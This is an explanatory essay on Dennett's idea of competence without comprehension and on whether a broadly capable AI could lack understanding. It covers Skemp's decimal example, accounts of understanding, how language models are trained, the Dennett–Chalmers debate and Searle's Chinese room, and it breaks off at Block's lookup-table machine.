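# Competence without comprehension, and whether a general intelligence could be dumb

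## What competence, comprehension and general intelligence mean

Competence without comprehension is the ability to do something well without understanding it. The phrase comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who applied it to both natural selection and computers. Most people have a good deal of it. They can do long division or bake bread from a recipe with little idea why the steps work. The matter is more serious with machines, because a machine might one day do well in nearly every field and still understand little or nothing in any of them.

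*Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (Skemp, 1976) gives an everyday example of competence without comprehension. Skemp, a mathematics educator, was helping a boy who had learned to multiply decimals by dropping the decimal points, multiplying the whole numbers, and putting the point back so that the answer had as many decimal places as the two original numbers combined. For 0.3 × 0.4, this gives 3 × 4 = 12, which becomes 0.12. The method always works for multiplication, but the boy did not know why, and he went on to use it for division, where he got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6 instead of 8. He had also learned to find the third angle of a triangle by subtracting the other two from 180°. He got ten questions right that way and the next five wrong, because those five asked for exterior angles.

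The decimal trick works for multiplication because a tenth of a tenth is a hundredth, so you add the decimal places. In division the tenths cancel, since 48 tenths contain 6 tenths eight times. A pupil who understands this needs no separate rule for dividing.

Competence is reliable success at a task, judged by results alone. Comprehension, or understanding, is a grasp of why something is so, which makes it possible to explain, predict, correct errors and handle new cases. The boy was competent at multiplying decimals by any marking scheme, but he had almost no comprehension of what he was doing.

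Skemp calls the boy's condition "instrumental understanding", or "rules without reasons", and contrasts it with "relational understanding", which is knowing both what to do and why. He saw advantages in learning rules this way. They are easier to learn and produce right answers sooner. They are also often quicker and more reliable to use because they draw on less knowledge, so even mathematicians who know the reasons use them. But the pupil has to memorise which problems each method fits, and has to learn another method for each new class of problem. He may also be unaware that he lacks relational understanding. Skemp remarks that if a child who has just learned "length times breadth" is told he does not really understand area, he will point to his row of correct answers.

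### Knowing how and knowing that

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction in 1949 between knowing *that* and knowing *how*. Knowing that means knowing a truth, for instance that bishops move diagonally. Knowing how means being able to do something well, for instance play chess. Knowing how and knowing that are poor matches for competence and comprehension, respectively.

Ryle argued against the idea that an action is intelligent only if the person first consults a rule and then carries it out. He pointed out that people can consult rules well or badly, since they have to pick the relevant rule out of thousands and see how it applies to the situation. If doing that well always required consulting a further rule, nobody could ever begin. Many intelligent performances also have no stated rule behind them. A witty person cannot give the recipe for her jokes, and a child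 can learn chess by watching which moves the other players allow. Skemp's boy, by contrast, could recite his rule perfectly, so the ability to recite principles cannot be what distinguishes comprehension.

Ryle did not count every success as know-how, either. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a drilled circus seal performs without a slip, but nobody calls either intelligent for it. A skilled person notices lapses, corrects them and adjusts when conditions change. A single bull's-eye is weak evidence of a soldier's skill, because it could be luck. Better evidence is how he responds when the wind picks up or the target moves, and perhaps what advice he gives the man beside him.

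Ryle's know-how therefore requires more than competence as defined above; the clock, for example, has competence but no know-how. Ryle's know-how also includes some of what belongs to comprehension, such as catching errors and coping with new cases. We can still use his method of judging whether someone understands by considering what they would do in other circumstances, beyond a single performance.

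### Four accounts of understanding

Philosophers disagree about what it is to grasp why something is so. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, match four families of answer to questions a doctor might ask before trusting an AI model's diagnosis. Do the model's answers track what an intervention on the disease would change? Does it also succeed on unfamiliar cases? Are its answers to related questions coherent? Has it compressed its cases into an underlying rule? The same questions apply to the boy.

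**Causes.** The oldest answer is that understanding is knowledge of causes. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* traces it back at least to Aristotle. On this view, a person who knows that an eclipse occurred comes to understand why when she learns what caused it. Stated this simply, the account seems to count too much as understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) includes a counterexample from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She knows the cause, but one would expect her to keep asking questions until she saw how the moon's pull makes the water rise and fall. Many versions of the account therefore require a grasp of what would happen if things were different. The natural test is to change one factor and ask what follows.

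Arithmetic has no causes in the ordinary sense, but many philosophers treat causation as one kind of dependence among several, and the boy can tell us what he thinks the answer depends on. He is wrong about this. If both numbers in 4.8 ÷ 0.6 become ten times larger, the correct answer is still 8, but the boy's answer changes from 0.08 to 8 because 48 ÷ 6 has no decimal places to count.

**Control over reasons.** The philosopher Alison Hills takes understanding to consist in what she calls cognitive control. Someone may accept, on another person's word, that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, and still have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. She lacks the ability to work with the relation between them, for example by drawing further inferences from it. On this view, the test is whether someone can explain the reason, apply it to a new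 case, and say what follows if the reason no longer holds. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen. The boy passes as long as every new case is a multiplication, but fails when he is given a division.

Philosophers disagree about how much understanding depends on being able to explain something in words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a chicken-sexer, who can know the sex of a chick without being able to give any reasons for the judgement, with a person who supposedly understands the American Civil War but cannot explain anything about it. The second description sounds wrong to many philosophers, though some accept that a person can understand something without being able to put it into words.

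**Connections.** Other philosophers, including Jonathan Kvanvig, take understanding to be a grasp of how the pieces of information about a subject relate to one another. We can test for this by asking related questions and checking whether the answers agree. The boy's division method gives 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6, so 0.08 × 0.6 should give 4.8, but his multiplication method gives 0.048. He has no occasion to notice that the two methods contradict each other because he learned them as separate procedures. A false theory can also be coherent, so Kvanvig requires the information to be true as well.

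**Compression.** Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, tells of a fellow student who memorised an entire proof in logic so as to write it out quickly in an exam. Had he forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. A seasoned logician does not have the proof by heart. She has its main idea, the rules of the system and some general technique, and rebuilds the rest when she needs it. For Wilkenfeld that is what understanding is: a small store of accurate information, together with the ability to generate a great deal of useful information from it. To make "small" precise he borrows a measure called minimum description length. Write *H* for a general hypothesis about some data *D*, and *L* for the length of a description. The best hypothesis is the one that makes

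*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* given *H*)

as small as possible. A long string that alternates between 0 and 1 needs only the rule "it alternates", the first digit and the length. A string with no pattern has to be stored whole. As a test, one can remove a step and see whether the person is able to restore it.

On multiplication alone, Wilkenfeld's measure would put the boy ahead of a classmate who had memorised several hundred answers, because his trick compresses an endless table of products into one line. He does less well on decimals in general, because he needs separate rules for multiplying, dividing and adding, where a single idea about tenths and hundredths would cover all three. Skemp noticed that pupils who learn areas by rule likewise have separate formulas for triangles, parallelograms and trapeziums, and never see that all of them come from the rectangle.

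So the compression account gives an answer only relative to a subject and a purpose. Wilkenfeld accepts this, since his definition compares one person with another in a given context. He also concedes that some compressions don't help. A quick rule for a run of similar symbols in a proof would save storage without helping anyone understand the proof. He replies that people hardly ever compress in that way, and that his account concerns people. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the account harder to apply to machines. A computer could easily store a proof that way, so compression is weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person.

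All four accounts agree that the boy does not understand division of decimals. They differ over how much he understands about multiplication, but this matters less than it seems to, because understanding comes in degrees. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses the example of explaining why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child who answers that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round has some understanding. The same answer would not meet the higher standard of an undergraduate seminar, and the undergraduate's answer would not satisfy a panel of astrophysicists. Wei builds a formal logic in which anyone who meets a higher standard also meets the lower ones, and ideal understanding means meeting every standard on an endless list. For a machine, too, the useful question is usually how much it understands about a particular subject.

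### Understanding and conscious experience

Understanding often comes with a feeling that something has clicked. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by the psychologist Frank Keil that supports at least the claim that it is not sufficient. People commonly believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but they are often far off when they try to explain it.

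*Functional understanding* is understanding defined by what it enables a system to do, with no claim about conscious experience. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, makes nearly the same distinction, between the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks and the embodied, experiential understanding that humans have. Lin argues that current language models have a substantial amount of functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the experiential kind. A reader can reject either claim and still accept the distinction. From here on, "understanding" and "comprehension" mean functional understanding unless conscious experience is explicitly mentioned.

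Defining understanding by what a system can do may seem to make it just more competence, since a machine that was competent at everything, including explaining and correcting errors, would understand by definition. One difference is that competence attaches to one task at a time, while understanding shows in a whole group of abilities that have a common source. Another is how the system produces its answers. Queloz and Beckmann consider a diagnostic model that scores 95% on a standard test. A model could reach that score by relying heavily on superficial cues, so two models with the same score may deserve very different amounts of trust when an unusual patient comes in. The doctor cannot simply look up how the model did on similar patients, because which patients count as similar depends on the causes of the illness, which she is trying to find out. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that one has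 to look at the process inside the model that produces the output.

This seems too strong for routine cases, since a long record on similar patients is a good reason for trust, but the argument is hard to rebut for unusual cases. Functional understanding is therefore partly a matter of internal organisation, and we can look for it either by testing the system in conditions unlike those in which it learned or by examining how it works inside.

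### Breadth and depth

General intelligence is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. Researchers have expressed this definition mathematically, though some of their colleagues object to measuring intelligence on a single scale. The definition is only about results and does not include comprehension. Whether general intelligence requires comprehension therefore depends on how such systems have to work, and the answer does not follow from the definition.

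Systems can be compared on two axes, breadth and depth. Breadth is the range of tasks at which a system succeeds. Depth is how much comprehension lies behind that success, regardless of how high the system scores. A pocket calculator is narrow and shallow. It multiplies 12,345 by 67,890 without error, far better than nearly any human, but *Some thoughts about artificial stupidity and artificial dumbness* (Lieber, Mailly and colleagues, 2023) notes that it has no more awareness of what a number is than a clock has of the time. A repair program that contained a correct causal model of one type of engine, and could do nothing else, would be narrow and deep. It could work out the effect of any combination of faults, including ones no mechanic has met. Leibniz was broad and deep. He was one of the two inventors of the calculus and did original work in logic, law and history.

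The remaining combination is broad competence with shallow comprehension. A student who gets through every school subject on memorised methods, as Skemp's boy got through multiplication, is a partial example. A *dumb general intelligence* would be the extreme case, with competence in nearly every field and little or no comprehension in any. The student's example gives some reason to doubt that anything could go that far, because he needs another rule for each new class of problem, and the number of rules grows with the number of fields. But this objection concerns only how much must be memorised, and a machine can store far more than a schoolboy can.

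### Three meanings of "dumb"

People who argue about whether a powerful AI could be dumb often mean different things by "dumb". It may mean *without understanding*, which is the sense in "dumb general intelligence". It may mean *at or below human ability*, which is a judgement on results. Or it may mean *foolish about goals*, which describes an AI that is good at getting what it aims for but aims for the wrong thing.

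These senses are easily confused. Lieber and colleagues quote the French writer Eugène Marbeau as saying that dumbness does not understand while stupidity understands wrongly, which is about comprehension. They also observe that humans are often dumber than a pocket calculator, which is about results. In the sense of comprehension, the calculator is the dumb one. They also tell a joke that fits the third sense, in which a man reads in a magazine that his daily bottle of Bordeaux could seriously damage his health, and so he gives up reading. He has understood the article, and his plan works as a way of avoiding bad news.

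Any of the three can occur without the others. A calculator lacks understanding, but it beats people at arithmetic and has no goals, foolish or otherwise. A bright six-year-old is well below adult ability in most things, but may understand quite well why sharing twelve sweets among four friends gives three each. So showing that a machine gets superhuman results does not refute someone who calls it dumb because it lacks understanding. Similarly, a machine's pursuit of a disastrous goal does not show that it failed to understand anything.

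### Neural networks and language models

Most of the machines in this debate are neural networks. A neural network is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, puts the sum through a simple function (one common choice turns every negative sum into zero) and passes the result to the next layer. At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. To train the network, engineers feed in an example, compare the output with the desired answer and express the error as a single number. The training program then uses calculus to work out which way a small change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves every weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody writes the procedure that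 the network ends up with, or can simply read it off the weights afterwards.

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer, reason and act. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the network produces a probability for every token that might come next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. This is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. As Lin explains, this first stage of training leaves an approximation of which continuations are likely after which contexts, spread across the network's weights, rather than a table of ready-made completions. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and on people's judgements about which of several answers is better.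 This changes the same weights that hold what the model learned from text. When someone uses the finished model, the weights stay fixed. The software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It may also treat some of the output as a command, for example to search a database, and feed the result back in.

In both kinds of training, the error depends only on the output. As long as the examples are all multiplications, a network that has memorised them, one that uses a trick like the boy's, and one that works from the principle will all have the same low error.

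## Natural selection and the computing machine

Natural selection, like the training of a neural network, depends only on results. A moth whose wings match the local tree bark is harder for birds to find, so it tends to leave more offspring, and after many generations most of the moths match the bark. The process requires no understanding of moths, birds or trees. Dennett drew the idea of competence without comprehension from natural selection and from the digital computer.

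In 1868 Robert Beverly MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained that the whole theory came down to the absurd claim that, to make a beautiful machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". He called this a "strange inversion of reasoning" because it gave "Absolute Ignorance" the role that everyone had given to "Absolute Wisdom". Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), thinks MacKenzie described the theory very well and was wrong only to be outraged by it. Before Darwin, people explained a well-made thing by a maker who understood more than the thing did. In Darwin's account, simple things came first and understanding developed late. Dennett credits the mathematician Alan Turing with a similar inversion, the idea that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is.

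### Termites and clerks

Some termites build mounds several metres high, with passages that ventilate the nest. No termite has a plan of the mound. Since the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé studied them in the 1950s, biologists have explained the building by local rules. In simplified form, a termite picks up a pellet of soil, carries it around, and is more likely to drop it where other termites have recently dropped theirs. At first the pellets land anywhere, but when a few land together by chance, more termites add to them and the heap grows into a pillar. Where two pillars stand close together, termites add more soil to the sides that face each other, and the pillars lean inwards until they form an arch. Biologists still dispute which cue the insects respond to (a chemical in the saliva, moisture, or the curve of the surface), but on each account a termite reacts only to its immediate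 surroundings.

In an interview excerpted in *Evolution of the mind* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2017), Dennett compares a termite castle with Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família. The two look alike, but Gaudí planned his building in advance. *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) describes animals that build without a plan by borrowing a principle from espionage, which is to give each agent only the information it needs for its share of the mission. Commando teams follow the opposite principle, and every member learns as much as possible about the whole project so that the team can improvise when something goes wrong. A film of a weaverbird making its nest might look the same as a film of a child copying it, so one has to change the circumstances to tell the two kinds of design apart. Beavers, for instance, hate the sound of running water, and when a researcher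 called Wilsson played them recordings of it through loudspeakers, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) used "the computer" to mean a person doing sums on paper. Many people who did this for a living had degrees in mathematics. In his account, the few symbols this person can take in at a glance, together with her current "state of mind", determine her next move. She changes one symbol or looks at a nearby square of the paper, and perhaps enters a new state of mind. Turing broke anything more complicated into several moves. Recognising "Theorem 157767733443477" in a very long paper takes several, because one has to compare the number figure by figure, possibly ticking the figures off. He could then describe a machine with one internal setting for each state of mind. He also showed that a written note could replace the state of mind. The person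 could do one step, write a note explaining how to carry on, and forget all about it, as long as the note was good enough for her to do the next step and write the next note.

Real clerks had come close to this. When the French government wanted enormous new tables of logarithms at the end of the eighteenth century, Gaspard de Prony divided the work among three groups. The largest had about eighty people, most of whom knew only how to add and subtract.

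Long addition can be done with even less knowledge. Give a clerk a slip of paper that reads 0 and a table with 200 lines, one for each combination of a top digit, a bottom digit and the number on the slip (10 × 10 × 2). He starts with the right-hand column, finds the matching line, writes down the digit it gives, changes the slip if necessary and moves one column to the left. To add 478 and 356 he uses these three lines:

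| Top digit | Bottom digit | Slip | Write | New slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The answer is 834. If the slip had read 1 at the end, he would have copied that 1 in front of the answer. The same 200 lines will add any two whole numbers, however long, if zeros fill out the shorter one. The clerk doesn't need to know that the marks are numbers, and the method would work as well with pictures of ten different animals.

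But suppose someone asks the clerk to add in base eight, where 7 and 5 make 14 (one eight and four ones). His table still gives 12. A person who understood carrying could write out a new table in a few minutes, but the clerk could not, because his table doesn't show why the slip changes.

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a machine of this kind can go beyond addition and carry out any procedure that a person could follow step by step from fixed rules. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "procedure" is an informal notion, but nearly everyone accepts it. An obvious objection is that somebody who understood arithmetic wrote the clerk's table, so the comprehension has only moved from the clerk to the table's author. Turing showed that a system can follow instructions without understanding them, but Dennett also needs Darwin, who showed that something very like instructions can come about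 without an author.

### The ladder of creatures

Dennett thinks comprehension is real, but that it comes in degrees and consists of competences. Our cells contain trillions of protein machines that carry, copy and proofread, and none of them understands anything. If the other abilities of living things come from parts like these, Dennett sees no reason why comprehension should be an exception. He also denies that real comprehension begins at any particular point. Big Think quotes him as saying that a small child "sorta understands" her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", much as he sorta understands E = mc².

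He illustrates the gradual path with a ladder of four kinds of creature. All of them improve by trying out candidates and discarding the bad ones, but they discard them in different places. Suppose a common berry is poisonous.

- *Darwinian creatures* have fixed behaviour. Some hatch with a taste for the berry and die young, and those that hatch with a dislike of it live to reproduce.
- *Skinnerian creatures*, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, learn by trial and error. One of them eats the berry, falls ill and avoids it afterwards, provided that the first berry does not kill it.
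- *Popperian creatures*, after the philosopher Karl Popper, first try an action out in some inner stand-in for the world. In Popper's phrase, this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".
- *Gregorian creatures*, after the psychologist Richard Gregory, use tools that others have made, above all words. One of them reads in a field guide that the berry is poisonous.

The Popperian creature matters most to the question of whether competence can do without comprehension. Its inner trials are useful only if they usually turn out as the real ones would, so the creature needs a world model, an internal representation that contains a good deal of information about how part of the world is arranged and changes. A creature that can work out what would happen if it ate the berry already passes a simple version of the causal test for understanding.

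Dennett admits that the ladder is a simplification, and other philosophers have found gaps in it. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, adds "Humean creatures", which learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. This associative learning involves no trial and error, so it does not fit Dennett's view that all improvement comes from generating candidates and testing them. It is also very widespread, and even a nematode worm with 302 neurons can do it. In the survey of invertebrates that Godfrey-Smith uses, every kind of animal that learns by trial and error can also learn by association, but not the other way round. So he does find something like a ladder within the evolutionary tree, though trial-and-error learning probably evolved several times on separate branches.

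Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, questions the step from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures. In trial-and-error learning, the world selects among the creature's actions. A Popperian creature selects among inner trials before it acts, and Clatterbuck asks how it can do this without a little person in its head to judge the results. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), Dennett concedes that he had skimped on this and offers only a sketch of an answer. In a simple Popperian creature, some options might have a bad "smell", an instant feeling of aversion that earlier evolution or learning has attached to them. For example, a rat that falls ill after eating a food once will avoid that food for good. This is much faster than ordinary trial and error, but it is easy to trick. A rat that drinks harmless sweetened water and then falls ill because of an experimenter's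 injection will avoid sweetened water. Dennett calls the mechanism "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model". The rat is a good example of a mechanism partway between a blind rule and a grasp of causes.

### What blindness costs

Natural selection is a kind of general problem solver. It has produced powered flight four times (in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats), along with sonar, antifreeze and the human brain. It is the best candidate for broad competence without comprehension, but it has been extraordinarily slow and wasteful.

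Natural selection uses up an organism every time it tests a design. In a 2019 debate with Dennett, the philosopher David Chalmers cited an estimate that about 10²⁹ animals have lived on Earth, most of them worms (Brockman 2019, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*). The process was also slow. Godfrey-Smith puts the origin of animals between 700 million and a billion years ago, after roughly three billion years of microbes, and learning by association may have appeared only about 600 million years ago. A programmer can now take an afternoon to write a program that learns simple associations.

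Selection also loses most of the good ideas that turn up. Suppose that a new mutation gives its bearer on average 1 + *s* surviving offspring that carry it, where a neutral mutation would give 1. Let *p* be the chance that its line survives in a large population. The line dies out only if the lines of all the offspring die out, and if the number of offspring varies at random in the usual way this gives

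1 − *p* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*p*)

For small *s*, the solution is close to *p* = 2*s*, a result the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. About 2% of mutations with a 1% advantage therefore last. The rest disappear by chance, usually within a few generations. Those that last still take roughly 3,000 generations to spread through a population of a million.

The other drawback is that selection cannot plan. It keeps whatever works slightly better now, so it can get stuck with a design when every small change would make things worse. In the giraffe, the nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and comes back up. The route was direct in fish, and it lengthened little by little as necks did. An engineer would reroute the nerve in one go. Dennett makes the same point with a map of hills, on which height stands for how well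 a design works. People can notice a higher peak across a valley and look for a way to reach it. He says that tobacco plants would have no chance of acquiring firefly genes and glowing in the dark unless people put the genes there.

Natural selection provides only limited evidence about machines. It shows that very broad competence can arise without any comprehension, given billions of years and a vast number of deaths. Nor can anyone give it a specific problem to solve by a deadline, because it favours whatever reproduces, and abilities such as flight and sonar are by-products. Plant breeders do direct selection towards particular problems by choosing which plants reproduce, but then the breeder supplies some of the comprehension.

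### Does enough competence amount to comprehension?

Dennett's argument can seem to support two opposite conclusions. In his reply to Clatterbuck, he writes that comprehension is "almost always optional", which suggests that a machine could do a great deal without it. But his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, as Thomas Nagel quotes it in The New York Review of Books, describes competences that build up over time into "ever more competent—and hence comprehending—systems". On that view, a machine competent enough at enough things would understand them, and a dumb general intelligence could not exist.

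Dennett's book also contains a rule, which Clatterbuck quotes, against crediting an animal with comprehension if competence alone can explain its behaviour. This rule is hard to reconcile with the "hence". If comprehension consists of competences, a full enough description of them will always explain the behaviour, and we could never attribute comprehension to anyone under the rule.

The two cases differ in what lacks comprehension. Natural selection shows that the process that makes a thing can lack it. The clerk shows that the parts of a calculation can lack it. His whole system of clerk, slip and table lacks it too, but that system can only add. Neither case shows what a single system competent in nearly every field would be like. So the two inversions are compatible with a dumb general intelligence but do not establish that one is possible, and the "hence" needs a separate argument.

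Dennett's best argument for comprehension concerns novelty. Need-to-know designs rely on the world staying the way it was when they evolved. They do well in simple, regular surroundings, but the more varied the surroundings, the more useful it is to know about the whole project. At the 2019 debate, an audience member asked whether a superintelligence that did not think would be "a dumb superintelligence". Dennett answered with a definition he credited to the psychologists Jean Piaget and Guy Claxton: "Intelligence is knowing what to do when you don't know what to do." Instinct and training cover familiar cases, and an intelligent creature thinks about the problem when neither applies. Dennett added that a system could get all the benefits of testing its ideas internally without being conscious.

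This makes it likely, but does not prove, that a broadly competent system will have some functional understanding, since handling new cases is part of what "understanding" means. A system with a vast number of need-to-know routines might rarely meet a case that none of them covered, and from the outside it would be hard to distinguish from one that understood.

### Critics of the clerk

Some philosophers deny that any number of steps like the clerk's could add up to understanding. The best known is John Searle, whose Chinese room is the subject of the next section. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised an older objection when he remarked that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate", as Lupacchini (2026) reports. In the philosopher Stuart Shanker's reading, which *what computing means* summarises, Turing had the relation between people and machines backwards. Calculating means following rules, which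 one can do rightly or wrongly, and people set and uphold those rules. A machine only stands in for people in a narrow part of the practice.

The clerk's table illustrates this objection. If a misprint made it give 5 for 8 + 6, the clerk would write 5 every time, and nothing in his procedure would detect the mistake. It is a mistake because other people know what addition is. But the objection may apply only to systems as simple as the clerk's. A system that checked its sums by subtracting and traced the discrepancy to the faulty line would have a standard of its own, at least in a modest sense. Biology also has standards that nobody set, since a heart can pump badly regardless of what anyone thinks about it.

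The physicist Roger Penrose argues that understanding cannot be computational. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* explains that his argument starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. According to the argument, a machine bound by those rules cannot prove the statement, but a human mathematician can see that it is true. The usual reply is that she can see this only if she knows that the rules are consistent. A machine can also prove, from the rules themselves, that the statement is true if the rules are consistent. Penrose would have to show that people can reliably tell whether very complicated sets of rules are consistent, which they cannot do.

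Nagel finds much of Dennett's account "true and insightful", including the point that a mindless machine can do arithmetic. But he rejects Dennett's claim that consciousness is a kind of illusion, because he thinks we are immediately aware of colours and sounds in a way that no description of neurons captures. He may well be right about that, but his objection is about conscious experience and does not affect the question of functional understanding.

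### Tools or colleagues

Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, writes that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He treats the idea of AI surpassing its makers and taking over as something like an urban legend. Each step towards giving machines too much authority makes sense at the time. It would be foolish to do large sums by hand when a calculator is faster and almost never wrong. If a machine diagnoses illnesses better than any doctor, patients should benefit from it, and a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. Meanwhile people lose the skills they no longer use, and they credit the machine with more understanding than it has, so they ask it to do things it was never meant for.

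In his 2017 book, Dennett repeated the warning in terms of comprehension, writing that people will "over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools". He also proposed remedies, which Maden (2024) quotes in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*. He wanted people to ridicule software that puts on a human personality, and the law to make advertisers list a system's known gaps, as drug companies list side effects. He thought makers who deliberately hid the gaps should go to jail.

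This warning is sensible even to someone who thinks machines understand a fair amount. A machine that understands nothing, such as a calculator, is harmless enough on the cases it handles well. It causes trouble when it is given a case it cannot handle, especially if its users have forgotten how to recognize such cases.

In 2019 Dennett and Chalmers agreed that superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans in virtually all intellectual domains, is possible in principle. Dennett compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible but which nobody will build because it would cost too much and serve no purpose. He wanted "smart tools" rather than artificial colleagues that would share responsibility for decisions.

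Chalmers found this vision beautiful but doubted it was realistic. Navigation apps used to only show drivers the route, and then Tesla added a button that lets the car follow the route itself. He expected the same in finance, science and war, because people are slow and whoever takes them out of the process gains an advantage. He also expected AI systems to become better than people at designing AI systems, and then to design even better ones, though he did not expect human-level AI within twenty years. Dennett thought the enthusiasts had underestimated the difficulty by orders of magnitude. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so Chalmers was the better forecaster, at least on autonomy.

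Dennett and Chalmers also differed about what makes a machine dangerous. Dennett saw the danger in the gap between what a machine understands and what people think it understands. Chalmers said that what matters for human survival is what a system can do, and that goals together with the power to achieve them are "already enough to get the party going". Both views give reason to worry about a dumb general intelligence.

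## The Chinese room and the giant lookup table

A clerk with the right table can add without knowing that the marks on his paper stand for numbers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself handling Chinese symbols in the same way, and concluded that no computer could understand anything just by running a program.

Searle had in mind a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer that he did not. The story never mentions this, but the program contains general information about restaurants. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understands the story, a view Searle called "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats programs as useful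 tools for studying the mind.

In the thought experiment, Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and the book tells him which symbols to pass back. He recognises them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the sheets contain a story and some questions, or that he is passing back answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English.

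### Searle's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. If strong AI is right, there is some program that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program, whatever it is, by following rules about the shapes of symbols.
3. He would still understand no Chinese.
4. If he understood no Chinese, nothing else in the room would understand it either.
5. Connecting the program to cameras and motors would only bring in more symbols and send out more symbols.

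From the first four premises it follows that running a program is never enough for understanding. The fifth extends the conclusion to robots.

Searle's explanation is that a program has "only a syntax but no semantics". Syntax is the rules for arranging and replacing symbols, and semantics is what the symbols mean. He thinks the program lacks intentionality, the property of being about something, as a thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers. He accepts that a machine can think, since he regards the brain as a machine that does. In his view, brains produce intentionality through their chemistry and biology, and something made of different material might do so too if it had the same causal powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that his wider target was functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, not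 the material it is made of.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

Supporters of the systems reply reject premise 4. They agree that the man understands no Chinese, but they think the whole system understands it. That system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. If his opponents say that his head now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, he replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one only connects one squiggle with another. He adds that if good input and output with a program in between were enough for understanding, we might have to say that the stomach understands things,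 because one can describe digestion as information processing.

The memorisation answer depends on the principle that if a person can't do something, no part of him can do it. That principle is false for many abilities. Part of the brain works out how far away things are from small differences between the images in the two eyes, even in people who can't do the geometry. Searle could reply that judging distance in this way isn't understanding. He may be right, but he would then be assuming that processing of this sort is never understanding, which is what he set out to prove. He makes the same complaint about his opponents, who he thinks simply insist that the system must understand because its answers are good. Both complaints have some merit, and the thought experiment alone does not settle the matter.

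Supporters of the robot reply reject premise 5. They would put the computer inside a robot that sees through a camera, walks about and hammers nails. Its symbol for a hamburger would then have some connection with real hamburgers. Searle first points out that they have given up the claim that a program is enough by itself. He then imagines the room, with himself still in it, inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he knows none of this and his job is the same.

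This shows that the man inside the robot would not understand, but the robot's defenders can again say that the question is whether the robot as a whole understands. A robot that brings a hamburger when someone asks for one in Chinese also has an ability that the original room lacks. Whether or not this ability amounts to intentionality, it gives us more ways to test what the robot can do with its symbols.

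Searle applies his argument to every program, however it works. One objector suggested simulating each nerve cell in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replied by imagining a man who opens and shuts valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He says that a computer's understanding is zero, not partial like his own understanding of German. If he is right, every general intelligence that runs on a digital computer will be dumb in his sense, even one that explains things, corrects its own errors and copes with new cases better than any human. So his argument cannot help us tell a machine with functional understanding from one without it. For that we would need to know what is in the rule book, which Searle says very little about.

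### Block's machine

In the 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block described a machine with the simplest possible rule book. He was arguing against a popular reading of the Turing test, which held that passing the test is what intelligence *is*. In the test, which Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

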